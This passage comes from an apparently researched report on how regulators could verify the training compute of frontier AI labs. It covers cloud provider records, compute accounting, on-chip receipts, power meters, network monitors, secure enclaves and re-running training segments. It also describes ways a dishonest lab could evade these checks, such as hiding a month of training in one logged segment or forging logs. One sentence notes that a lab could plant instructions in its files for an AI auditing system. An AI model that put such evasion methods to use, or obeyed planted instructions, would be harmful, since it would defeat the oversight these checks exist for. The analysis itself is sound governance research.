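The Department does not appear to have finalised the rule. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, still listed it as a proposal in March 2025, two months after President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the 2023 Biden order that had called for the reports on training runs. The customer checks didn't depend entirely on that order, because the rule also rested on an older one about cyberattacks. Ansari argues that the 2023 order showed that reporting by cloud providers was operationally feasible. That seems too generous, because nobody has to file reports under a proposed rule.

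American policy has since focused on keeping China from using advanced chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) describes a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced chips for a data centre if they know it will give companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's total is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. The unit also avoids the ambiguity over number formats that affected the old cluster threshold, because halving the bits and doubling the speed leaves the total unchanged.

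According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), data centres must carry out robust checks on their customers and their customers' owners to comply. An operator that does this will know who is renting and how much capacity they have, information a certifier would also want. However, the limit applies to capacity, not training. At 40% utilisation, 760 H100s would take more than a year to reach even 10^25 FLOP.

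The Cloud Security Act, a bill introduced in June 2026, would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse of their services to the Department of Commerce (IANS, *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole*, 2026). These reports could expose some secret projects, but they wouldn't give an auditor regular figures for a known lab.

### Labs with several landlords, or none

A single cloud provider's statement is less useful now that some leading labs train their models at their own sites. Google trains its Gemini models on its own chips in its own data centres, and xAI built its own site in Memphis, so there is no independent provider to vouch for training done there.

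An auditor would have to collect statements from all of a lab's cloud providers and convert the chip-hours to FLOP separately for each kind of chip. Anthropic, for example, has several providers. In October 2025 it announced that it would use up to a million of Google's TPU chips, while Amazon was running a cluster of nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips for Anthropic. The next month, it committed to buying $30 billion of computing from Microsoft and announced plans for $50 billion of data centres built with the company Fluidstack. OpenAI also made large agreements in 2025 with Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and Amazon.

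The providers also have a stake in the result. Amazon and Google have each invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI after its restructuring in October 2025, and soon afterwards agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. All three also train their own models.

Heim and colleagues warned in 2024 that a lab and a provider with close financial ties have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, because both profit from rapid progress. Competition can create the opposite incentive. As a shareholder, Google gains if Anthropic avoids a costly legal duty, but as the developer of Gemini, it might gain if a regulator slows Anthropic down. These two interests don't necessarily cancel out.

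Heim and colleagues suggest extra outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers, and rules to keep providers sufficiently independent of their customers. They would also consider licensing the providers. For labs that own their data centres, they suggest that regulators may need to inspect the sites directly. They compare the problem to supervising corporations that run their own banks.

### Privacy and competition

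The 2024 proposal would have applied to providers of all sizes. *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), from the trade body i2Coalition, describes most of the group's members, which include cloud providers and web hosts, as small or medium-sized. Critics said the broad identity checks would do little against cyberattacks, intrude on privacy and make American providers less competitive.

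Heim and colleagues propose avoiding much of this by checking only customers with enough chips to train a frontier model. That would leave a handful of large companies, and privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR protect individuals much more than companies. Providers also already hold most of the necessary records.

Foreign customers may still worry about what an American provider passes on to its government. Heim and colleagues note that in 2022 the US government used its surveillance powers to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts. They suggest that providers could report instead to the customer's own government, if it is an ally, and that government would share some of the information with the US under an agreement. Customers could also move to countries with weaker rules. To prevent this, Heim and colleagues propose an international standard like the one against money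 laundering, perhaps with access to advanced chips as the reward for joining, although they acknowledge that this could hurt the American chip industry.

Trade secrets are a harder problem when the cloud provider is a rival. Google already knows how many chip-hours Anthropic rents from it, so it would learn nothing by confirming the number to an auditor. But detailed readings from inside the chips could show Google how well Anthropic's engineers use them. The auditor could avoid this by asking Google only for the chip-hours and getting the utilisation from Anthropic, though it would then have to trust Anthropic for that part of the calculation.

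### What a provider's statement would add to an audit

Suppose the lab with 60,000 H100s gives its auditor a log covering 110 million chip-hours, but the provider's records show 130 million. At 34% utilisation, the missing 20 million hours are enough for 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twice the European threshold. The lab may have a good explanation, such as idle or broken machines, but with only the lab's log, the auditor would not have known to ask for one.

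If the two totals match, the auditor has independent evidence of how many computing hours the lab used. To help the lab hide hours, the provider would have to falsify records that it also uses to bill customers and report revenue. But the provider can't confirm which model the hours were used for, so the auditor still needs the lab's log and checkpoints.

A provider also can't vouch for machines it doesn't own. The auditor could check the lab's accounts for payments to other providers, but labs don't always pay for rented chips in cash. In an example from the 2024 proposal, an investor pays for part of its stake with credits for its own computers, so the auditor would need to read the investment agreements too. If the lab bought training text written by another company's model, the chip-hours used to generate that text would be in the other company's records.

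The provider's records would be no help with an efficiency claim, since two labs with identical bills could finish with very different models.

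## Can chips, power meters and network monitors count the computation?

Logs, invoices and cloud records come from companies that may have a stake in the result. Researchers have therefore proposed measuring the computation more directly, with processors attached to the chips, meters on the power supply and monitors on the network cables. They designed most of this equipment for treaties between governments that don't trust each other, such as the United States and China, but a domestic regulator could use the simpler versions.

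### Balancing the books

Much of this equipment would serve a method called compute accounting. The verifier works out how much computing a site could have done, subtracts the uses it has checked, and sees whether enough is left over for an undeclared training run. Under the procedure in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), the site's operator keeps a register of what each chip has done, and the verifier confirms as many entries as it can, for instance by re-running samples of the work. The operator then has to show that the unconfirmed chip-hours are too few for a violation.

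Suppose a site has 50,000 H100s. Over 30 days they can supply 36 million chip-hours, and the verifier confirms most of them:

| Use | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| One declared training run | 20.0 million |
| Answering customers | 9.0 million |
| Smaller experiments | 4.0 million |
| Idle or broken chips | 1.5 million |
| Unexplained | 1.5 million |
| Total capacity | 36.0 million |

The verifier should assume that anyone who used the unexplained hours used them well. An H100 peaks at about 2 × 10^15 FLOP per second in 8-bit arithmetic, and 60% is the top of the usual range of utilisation, which gives 1.2 × 10^15:

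1.5 × 10^6 hours × 3,600 seconds × 1.2 × 10^15 FLOP per second = 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP

That is too little for a run of 10^25 FLOP, so the site passes for the month. But a training run can last longer than a month. If another 1.5 million hours went unexplained the next month, the total would be 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, above the European threshold. The verifier therefore has to carry unexplained hours forward and add them up across all the sites a lab can use. At the same monthly rate, this site would take about 15 months to reach the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

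### Why the books never balance exactly

The example counts hours. If the verifier counts operations instead, even an honest lab's declared total won't match what its chips performed. Scher and Thiergart point out that a lab could declare a training run of 10^25 FLOP when its chips had performed 1.5 × 10^25, because they repeated calculations to save memory. That ratio is rather high, since repeating the whole forward pass adds only a third, but smaller ratios cause the same problem. The verifier can't tell from the totals whether the extra 5 × 10^24 FLOP were repeated work or something else.

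*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests three ways to do the accounting despite this. The simplest is to count chip-hours and assume that the lab ran its declared work efficiently. For a declared run of 10^25 model operations on H100s, which have a 16-bit peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, a verifier who thinks a good lab should reach 50% utilisation would allow 5.6 million chip-hours. An honest lab that reached only 40% would have used 6.9 million and would be unable to explain 1.4 million of them.

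The verifier could assume 40% instead, but then a lab that reached 50% would have 1.4 million hours to spare. Baker and colleagues would prefer a demanding but achievable figure, with technical help for labs that fall short. Rival countries might find this help hard to arrange because it would amount to a transfer of technology.

Their other two methods rely on physical measurements. The verifier could use power readings to estimate how many operations the chips executed, and agree with the lab in advance on how many of those may be repeats. A strict limit would leave less room for undeclared computation but make training less efficient, because some repetition is useful. Alternatively, the verifier could learn the physical pattern that each kind of declared work produces, such as how its power use varies over time, and accept only the hours whose measurements match.

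### Records made on the chip

In 2023, the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips keep evidence of the models they train. In Ansari's summary, a chip's firmware, its built-in low-level software, would periodically save a snapshot of the model's parameters and calculate a hash of it. A hash is a short string that would change if the snapshot changed, but nobody could reconstruct the snapshot from it. The chip would store the hashes or send them to a server that the verifier trusts.

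Inspectors would later collect the logs from a sample of chips. The lab would have to produce snapshots that match the hashes, along with the code and data that led from each snapshot to the next. Inspectors could use these to work out how many operations the training required. They could keep the sample small, because a large run uses many chips. If a run used 10,000 of a site's 50,000 chips, a random sample of 20 would have a 99% chance of including at least one of them.

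Petrie and Aarne (2025) warn in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that manual audits of this kind could expose sensitive information and take skilled engineers a long time. Labs might object less if the logs stayed on site and inspectors opened them only after an incident, as with an aircraft's flight recorder, or if regulators received them after a delay.

Petrie and Aarne's own design would have the hardware add up the computation. A small "guarantee processor" would sit beside each AI chip, and an enclosure would protect both from tampering. To verify past work, the enclosure only has to show signs of any tampering, but to prevent future violations, it also has to disable the chip in response.

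### Adding up the receipts

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) explains how these processors would count the computation in a training run. When a chip passes an intermediate result to another chip, its guarantee processor attaches a signed receipt for the operations that produced it. The next processor adds its own chip's work and issues a new receipt. The receipts form a trail from the random numbers the model started with to the finished model, and the operations they record add up to the training compute.

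The processors have to avoid counting the same work twice. Suppose chip A performs 3 units of work and sends the result to chips B and C, which each add 2 units. The receipts from B and C each show 5 units. If another chip then combines the two results, the total work that produced them is 7 units, not 10, because both receipts include A's 3. Each receipt therefore needs to record where the operations took place as well as how many there were.

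The lab's software could report the number of operations in each step as it runs. Multiplying two matrices of 2,048 rows and columns, for example, takes 2 × 2,048^3 operations, or about 1.7 × 10^10. The guarantee processor could recalculate a random part of the answer to confirm that the chip did the multiplication. Petrie and Aarne estimate that keeping up with one of the 192 computing units on an NVIDIA Blackwell chip would take about 1/192 of the chip's computing power, so the processor could check only a small sample.

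Finally, the processors could condense all the receipts into a single statement, such as "this model took less than 10^26 FLOP". Only that statement would have to leave the site, so the regulator would get something close to the narrow certificate it needs and learn almost nothing about the lab's methods.

The total from the receipts would still depend on how training compute is defined. The European count, for example, includes the compute used to generate private synthetic data that the lab then discards. Receipts for discarded samples would drop out of the total unless the designers treated choosing the best samples as a step that used all of them. Text that a lab generated on chips without guarantee processors would have no receipt. Petrie and colleagues recognise that training data can bring in uncounted compute and think the problem is probably solvable. But if a lab bought synthetic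 data from another company, that company would need to install the hardware too.

### How long the hardware would take

Building guarantee processors into new AI chips would be the most secure option and the slowest. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need 1 to 4 years to add them to all the leading designs. Older chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop being useful for frontier training, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years.

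Adding a separate device to existing chips would be faster. One candidate is the network card that connects a server's chips to the rest of the cluster, because much of the traffic in a large training run passes through it and data centres can already replace it. Amazon, for example, uses its own card in some NVIDIA systems. Updating the firmware or software of existing chips would be faster still, but the verifier would have to rely on whatever security the chips already have.

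That security has a poor record. In 2024, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's systems for protecting computations and proving what software is running, according to an Intel count that Baker and colleagues cite. Manufacturers often can't fix such flaws after making the chip, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Chips can already measure some of their own computation. According to Ansari, the H100 has performance counters that track floating-point operations, memory use and power. The counters are meant for debugging, and software can access them through the firmware, so they offer little protection against a lab that wants to falsify the readings. They could still help a regulator working with a cooperative lab by supplying the measured utilisation an auditor needs to convert chip-hours into FLOP.

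### What a power meter can rule out

A meter on the power cable avoids the problem of untrusted chips, because its readings don't pass through the lab's hardware or software. Every operation uses energy, so a verifier who knew how much could divide the total energy by that amount to get the number of operations. In 2025, Baker and colleagues thought this might be possible with small errors for any given kind of work, though they warned that the relationship between energy and operations was complex.

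In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested how well power monitoring would work against a lab trying to deceive the verifier. They concluded that power readings alone are a weak check.

The main difficulty is that an operation doesn't use a fixed amount of energy. A chip uses energy when its transistors switch, and the amount of switching depends on the number format, the values in the calculation and how far the data has to travel. Energy use also depends on voltage, which changes with the chip's clock speed. On NVIDIA's A100, the researchers found that the number format could change the energy per operation by a factor of 13.5, the values by 1.88 and the location of the data by 1.04. They couldn't control the clock, so they used physics to estimate a factor of about 1.5 for voltage.

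In these tests, an operation used between 0.79 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), so one joule could have powered anywhere from 5 × 10^10 to 1.3 × 10^12 operations. The chip also drew between 63 and 96 watts when idle, depending on its state and how recently it had been busy.

Kimpson and colleagues summarise the uncertainty as a ratio. They divide the most undeclared computation that the verifier can't rule out by the most computation the machine could have done in the same time, using the number format that the lab declared. A ratio of 0 would be a perfect check, and a ratio of 1 would mean that the verifier couldn't rule out undeclared computation equal to the machine's full capacity in that format.

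In the worst case, the ratio for the A100 was 1.16. This occurs when declared 16-bit work takes up 42% of the chip's capacity, and the calculation for one hour goes like this:

- The chip could perform 1.12 × 10^18 operations in 16-bit arithmetic, so the declared work is 4.7 × 10^17 operations.
- At 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules per operation, the declared work could honestly have used anything from 0.52 to 1.03 million joules. That leaves about 0.51 million joules of uncertainty.
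- Uncertainty about the chip's background power adds another 0.15 million joules.
- The cheapest operation that the researchers allow for takes 0.51 picojoules, so 0.66 million joules could pay for 1.30 × 10^18 operations, which is 1.16 times the chip's capacity.

The ratio can be greater than 1 because the A100 performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

This worst case is pessimistic because it assumes that every uncertainty favours the lab at the same time. To see how much undeclared work a lab could really hide, the researchers compared pairs of runs that used the same total energy, one honest and the other with undeclared work. In one pair, the undeclared work came to 0.41 of the chip's capacity, so the true limit for this chip is between 0.41 and 1.16.

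### How the ratio falls to 0.059

Even the figure of 1.16 assumes that the verifier has confirmed that the declared work ran, and in which number format. Kimpson and colleagues calculate how far the worst case would fall with further checks and assumptions, each added to the ones before:

| What the verifier adds | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Only the checks on the declared work and its number format | 1.16 |
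| Re-running the declared work to measure its energy use, with a trustworthy reading of the chip's clock | 0.34 |
| An assumption that any undeclared work costs at least as much energy per operation as parts of a real language model | 0.071 |
| An assumption that the chip was warm and loaded with data throughout | 0.059 |

No inspector could achieve the 0.059 ratio for power monitoring today. The last two reductions come from assumptions about what the lab would do. The reduction to 0.34 comes from a real check, re-running the work, but that check needs a reading of the chip's clock that the lab can't falsify, and nobody has a deployable way to get one. Without that reading, the ratio would stay at about 1. The researchers suggest that an antenna beside the rack might pick up the clock from the chip's radio emissions.

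The difference between these ratios matters at the scale of a data centre. In 30 days, 50,000 A100s could perform up to 4.0 × 10^25 operations in 16-bit arithmetic. If the ratios for one chip applied to the whole site, a ratio of 0.059 would allow 2.4 × 10^24 undeclared operations, which is below the European threshold, while a ratio of 0.41 would allow 1.7 × 10^25, which is above it. Kimpson and colleagues describe whether the ratios apply to a whole site as an open question.

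An external meter might also do worse than these tests. The researchers read the energy from a counter inside the A100, whereas a meter on the cable would include power lost in conversion and perhaps power used for cooling. They also tested only that model of chip, which NVIDIA introduced in 2020. But they used only the total energy, and a verifier might learn more from how the power rises and falls.

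Power meters are better suited to showing when chips were active, which is all a verifier needs from them to count chip-hours. This doesn't require knowing how much energy a single operation uses. In April 2026, Ansari rated power monitoring as ready to use for rough detection of large computing activity, but noted that nobody had published its false-alarm rate for AI training.

### Watching what enters and leaves

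A network monitor could help with undeclared work, though it would not measure that work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that would sit on every data cable between a cluster and the outside world. It would hash everything that passes and send only the hashes to the verifier, while the lab would keep the data.

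Later, the verifier could pick some of the hashes and require the lab to send the matching data to a secure facility. The facility would rerun the lab's declared model on the same inputs and check that the outputs matched. Random checks would be enough to deter widespread misreporting. If a lab had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one misreported record.

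Neither side would have to trust a processor the other supplied. Passive splitters in the optical cables would give the lab a copy of everything the verifier receives, so the lab could confirm that only hashes were leaving. The device would also standardise details of the traffic, such as its timing, so those details couldn't carry extra information.

But the device wouldn't count operations, and a lab could still run undeclared training inside the cluster. The aim is to make it impractical to get the results out unnoticed. A model with 100 billion parameters takes up about 200 gigabytes in 16-bit numbers. If the lab kept the model inside the cluster and offered it to customers, the model's answers would also have to pass through the device. The verifier would also need cameras or inspections to check that the cluster had no other connections.

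Cankaya and colleagues expect developing a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus a comparatively small amount for parts. This estimate doesn't cover equipping a real site. Their design is meant to work for clusters of 100,000 chips or more, and the lab would have to store all the data that the verifier might ask for.

Monitoring the traffic between chips inside a cluster would show much more of the computation, but the monitors would be much harder to install. Baker and colleagues explain that manufacturers would have to redesign the equipment that carries this traffic, some of which comes in the same package as the AI chips.

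Scher and Thiergart would use the network more simply, to limit how fast data can move. They would divide a site into pods of perhaps 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and slow ones outside it. The slow connections could carry the text of questions and answers but not the huge volume of updates that chips exchange in ordinary pretraining. One pod of 128 H100s could perform at most about 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP in 30 days, even at peak 8-bit speed, so the verifier could rule out a large pretraining run without accounting for every hour of chip use.

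This is one of the few proposals that needs no access to the lab's code and little new technology. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought it would take less than a year to develop. However, training methods are changing in ways that weaken it. Ansari reports that start-ups have pretrained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Reinforcement learning also weakens it, because much of the work is generating text, which a slow connection can carry. The pods could therefore contribute to a model's training compute despite the limit.

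### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues would combine this equipment with evidence from people. They describe six layers of verification, and hope that each could eventually detect violations on its own:

- security features built into AI chips
- network monitors
- sensors such as power meters, together with re-running samples of the declared work
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
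- national intelligence agencies.

The last three need no new technology and could start soonest. They work best when many people know about a project. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's paper on Gemini lists 1,254. Baker and colleagues warn that this protection could weaken as AI takes over more of the work. Interviews and whistleblowers could also expose attempts to tamper with the equipment, since large-scale tampering would need help from technicians.

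Receipts would be the best evidence of how much compute a model used, because they tie the count to that model. Compute accounting helps show that no compute was left out, but only at sites the verifier knows about. To find other sites, Baker and colleagues would track AI chips from the factory to their destruction.

None of the equipment measures efficiency, because that requires comparing a run with the one an older method would have needed, and the equipment can only record runs that took place.

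### What is ready now

Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-point scale: currently deployable, near-term, requires R&D, and speculative. Physical inspections are currently deployable. Counting operations on the chip and issuing receipts both require R&D. Ansari finds that the mechanisms governments would most need for a treaty are generally the least mature.

| Instrument | Readiness | What the verifier must trust | Can existing chips use it? |
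|---|---|---|---|
| Counters already on the chip | Available on the H100, but not secure (Ansari, April 2026) | The chip's maker, its firmware and the lab | Yes |
| Receipts from processors built into new chips | 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of serious work (Petrie and Aarne, April 2025) | The processor's design, its supply chain and the enclosure | No |
| Receipts from an added processor | Possibly under two years to design and test one version (Scher and Thiergart, November 2024) | The same, plus the connection between processor and chip | Yes |
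| Power meters that count operations | Unsolved (Kimpson and colleagues, November 2026) | The meter, a reading of the chip's clock and a check of the declared work | Yes |
| Network monitor around a cluster | A design without a demonstration device (Cankaya and colleagues, June 2026) | Its own parts of the device, and inspections for other connections | Yes |
| Limits on network speed | Under a year to develop (Scher and Thiergart, November 2024) | The network equipment, cameras and inspections | Yes |

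Devices can be fitted to existing chips, but not easily. Baker and colleagues estimate that precise measurements might need a sensor or network monitor for every chip, and therefore millions of devices. One sensor per rack would be much cheaper but leave larger errors. The lab also has to trust the devices, because a careless or malicious design could leak the lab's secrets or interfere with its work. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree on simple, open designs and take apart a random sample of devices to check that nothing has been added.

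Nobody appears to have used any of these instruments to certify a lab's training compute, but some early prototypes exist. Petrie and Aarne mention a guarantee device that takes detailed power measurements. They also mention two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, that are developing software to produce signed records of how a model was trained. The software relies on security features in existing processors. In April 2025, NVIDIA's version of those features was still in early access and worked only within a single server, while a frontier training run uses thousands of chips.

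Petrie and Aarne doubt that such software would withstand a government with unrestricted access to the machines. They think it may be secure enough for domestic regulation, because a company would find it harder than a government to hide a major effort to defeat it. A regulator could therefore start by comparing signed records and readings from the H100's existing counters with the cloud provider's chip-hours, years before hardware secure enough for a treaty is ready.

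## Can a training run be checked without exposing the lab's methods?

A compute total reveals very little about a lab's methods, but the evidence behind it reveals much more. A run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP, for example, could have trained 100 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens, or 50 billion on 30 trillion. The parameter and token counts would show a rival how the lab balances model size against the amount of data. The chip-hours would show how well its engineers use their hardware, and the code, data mix and training schedule make up most of the training recipe.

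Labs gain this knowledge through experiments. In the earlier example, a lab used 4 × 10^25 FLOP to find a recipe three times as efficient as its old one. A rival who saw the auditor's notes could learn the recipe without running those experiments. Efficiency claims are harder to check in private than compute totals, because confirming the factor of three requires someone to run the new recipe, which is the secret the lab wants to protect.

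### What the law protects

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission and everyone else involved in applying the Act to keep trade secrets, including source code, confidential. Officials may request only strictly necessary data. On a narrow reading, an official checking a compute figure could ask for token counts and chip logs but not for the data mix. Officials must protect the data they obtain with adequate cybersecurity and delete it when they no longer need it. The Commission may still share confidential information with regulators in countries with which it has a confidentiality agreement.

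It is safer to keep the evidence at the lab and release only the conclusion. A verifier that breaks a legal duty of confidentiality can be punished, but rivals will still know what it leaked. Each copy of the evidence is also another target for thieves, and a regulator's servers may be easier to break into than the lab's. If the verifier is a rival government, it may try to steal the lab's methods itself. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, plans for a verifier that is trying to steal the model, the code and the training data.

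### Sharing figures with rivals

Labs that want to compare figures with each other must also consider antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. On 18 September 2026, paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued the companies behind them. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the users argue that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement when they publicly backed Amodei's call for a slowdown six days earlier. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for some safety conversations. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the companies needn't wait for one.

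Exchanging compute figures could strengthen a case like this lawsuit, though the lawsuit itself isn't about them. If rivals told each other the sizes and dates of their planned training runs, each could see whether the others were holding back, which is the same information a cartel needs to police its members.

A general antitrust exemption looks unlikely. The Trump administration called the AI companies' request for one "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Most of the experts who answered the question about exemptions in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal one but welcomed guidance from regulators. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher argue in *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* (2026) that a state government could authorise AI safety cooperation instead.

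Labs could avoid most direct exchange of records by using a neutral body. Each lab would send its records only to that body, which would publish only whether each run was below an agreed limit. The body could also compare two labs' efficiency, which neither lab can do alone. There is some precedent in antitrust guidance that American agencies wrote for health care and that other industries also relied on. It was lenient towards surveys in which a third party collected the data and published only combined figures. The agencies withdrew it in 2023.

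The neutral body wouldn't make it legal for labs to agree to slow down, because courts can treat competitors who coordinate through an intermediary as having agreed with each other. A certificate that a regulator demands is legally safer than one that labs arrange among themselves. Even the plaintiffs in the September lawsuit say they don't object to companies asking the government for rules.

### Inspection at the lab

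The simplest way to keep evidence at the lab is to send the auditor there. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of an audit team could read the most sensitive material on site, under a restrictive non-disclosure agreement. They would use the lab's computers and leave with only their conclusions. This takes some weeks of skilled work and needs no new technology.

The lab has to trust the inspectors to keep its methods secret, since they will still remember a good training recipe after the audit. Anyone who understands the records well enough to audit them is also someone a rival might hire. Readers of the certificate have to trust the inspectors too, because nobody else sees the evidence.

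Software could replace some human auditors. Scher and Thiergart describe an AI system that would read the sensitive data and output only a harmless result, after which the lab could delete its copy. In 2024 they expected this to take one to four years. The system would have to resist manipulation, because a dishonest lab could plant instructions to it in the lab's own files.

### Secure enclaves

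A secure enclave is a sealed area of a processor. It encrypts its memory, so even the machine's owner can't read it, and it signs a statement of which program it is running. A lab and an auditor could agree on a program that reads the training records and outputs only a short result, such as "below 10^26 FLOP". The auditor would check the signature to confirm that the agreed program ran, without seeing the records.

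The arithmetic would take almost no time, but the answer would be accurate only if the records were. Running the training itself inside enclaves would tie the answer to the computation actually performed, but this isn't practical for large models. Jin, Zhang and colleagues explain in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) that a large model doesn't fit in one enclave's memory and that many AI chips have no reliable enclaves. Answering users' questions from inside an enclave is easier than training there, and according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Microsoft already offers a service that does this.

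Jin and colleagues' system trains the model on normal chips and uses a secure enclave only to check samples of the run. It divides the run into blocks, for example four layers of the model over three training steps, and records hashes of the numbers at each block's edges. The enclave then recomputes randomly chosen blocks and reports whether the results match the recorded hashes, and the parameters never leave the enclave. They designed the system for customers who pay a cloud company to adapt a model using their own data, so a lab that wants to keep its data secret would have to modify it.

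Everyone involved has to trust the company that made the enclave, despite the poor security record of such hardware. That may be acceptable for a domestic regulator. Cankaya thinks rival governments are unlikely to trust commercial vendors to resist foreign governments, or even their own.

Cankaya's alternative combines network monitors, which give the verifier only hashes, with an isolated room at the monitored site. The verifier would pick records for the lab to enter into computers in the room, and several machines from different makers would repeat the calculation and check each other's results. Only an answer in an agreed format would leave the room. Cankaya wants the system to cost less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%, but the design is still a working draft.

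### Re-running random segments

These designs depend on re-execution, which predates them. In 2021, Hengrui Jia and colleagues introduced proof-of-learning, in which the trainer saves checkpoints and records the data used between them. A verifier restores one checkpoint, repeats the training on the same data, and checks whether the result matches the next one. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) notes that other researchers later found ways to forge logs that pass this test with less computation than honest training requires.

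Jia and colleagues wanted to catch people who claimed training they hadn't done. A lab near a compute threshold has a motive to understate its training, so it would want a log of a smaller run that seems to lead to the same finished model.

The verifier can calculate how many segments to re-run with the same formula used for sampling a lab's project descriptions. If 1% of the segments are false, about 300 random re-runs give a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99^299 is just over 0.95). The number of re-runs needed hardly changes with the size of the training run. If a lab divided a run of 10^26 FLOP into 100,000 equal segments, 300 re-runs would take 3 × 10^23 FLOP, or 0.3% of the total. A thousand H100s could finish them in about nine days at 40% utilisation.

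Shorter segments take less compute to re-run, but the lab has to store more copies of the model. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang calculate that one copy of a model with 405 billion parameters takes up 810 gigabytes, so 100,000 copies would need 81 petabytes. If the lab saved only 1,000 copies, the verifier would have to re-run about 260 segments, a quarter of the run. Nguyen and colleagues reduce the storage by choosing which segments to check at intervals during training, so that the lab can delete the rest. The lab must commit to its hashes before each draw, because otherwise it could see which segments were chosen and falsify only the others.

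Re-running randomly chosen segments can easily miss hidden compute. A lab could save a checkpoint, train in secret for a month, and record the result as the end of one ordinary segment. Only one segment in 100,000 would be false, and 300 random re-runs would have a 0.3% chance of finding it. The verifier should also re-run the segments in which the model changed most, as Jia and colleagues did, and compare the log's dates with a cloud provider's records. The log's first checkpoint should contain random numbers generated from a seed that the verifier chose, so that the lab can't begin the log with a model it has already trained.

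### When honest results don't match

Even an honest re-run can end with slightly different numbers, because computers round their results and the order of additions affects the rounding. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits rounds 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. AI chips add thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the chip, the software and how much data they process at once.

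The verifier can accept any result that is close enough. *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for checking outsourced training, sets a boundary wide enough to accept honest runs on different hardware. But a dishonest lab could also make small changes that stay within that boundary.

Exact matches would remove the ambiguity. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that a verifier can reproduce a finished model's calculations to the last bit if they know the chip type, the software, the number format and how many requests the chip handled together. The exceptions were a few programs that add numbers in an unpredictable order. Cankaya also used an ordinary processor to predict the results of four types of NVIDIA chip.

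Training is harder to repeat exactly. When Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues made training repeatable for a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s, it ran 1.6% to 8.2% slower, with the larger slowdown on longer texts. Chips also make occasional errors that nobody notices. At published error rates, a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B would contain roughly a hundred to a thousand of them, so a single mismatch wouldn't prove that a lab had cheated.

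Re-execution does not by itself keep anything secret, because whoever repeats the training needs the model, the code and the data. Privacy depends on where the training is repeated, for example on the lab's own machines with an inspector watching.

### Signed training transcripts

In *Training Witnesses* (September 2026), Liu and Sharma try to move most of the verification work to the lab. Their system runs extra software alongside the training program. At every update, the software records fingerprints of the model's parameters, the data and the optimiser's state (the running averages that guide each update). It signs each record and links it to the one before, so nobody can change an old record without breaking the chain. It also repeats a random 1% of the updates during training. A verifier can then check the resulting records on a single processor core.

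Liu and Sharma tested models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. Training the largest took up to 1.19 times as long and used up to 1.11 times as much memory. If the slowdown were the same for a frontier model, the certificate would add up to $19 million to a run that cost $100 million in chip time.

The transcript was designed to let researchers trust each other's claims about training data, so it doesn't report FLOP. But it lists every update and specifies the program that performs them, so an auditor could multiply the number of updates by the operations in each. By the same arithmetic as before, an auditor who repeated 1% of the updates would have a 95% chance of catching at least one of 300 false ones, but would usually miss a single false update, even if it concealed a month of training.

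The signing software is the weak point, because it runs on the lab's own computers. Liu and Sharma scramble its code and assume that the lab can't copy it, alter it or imitate its signatures, but a frontier lab has excellent engineers and would have months to try. The verifier also needs the model's starting state and access to the finished model, so a lab that keeps its models private would still need an inspector on site.

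### Zero-knowledge proofs

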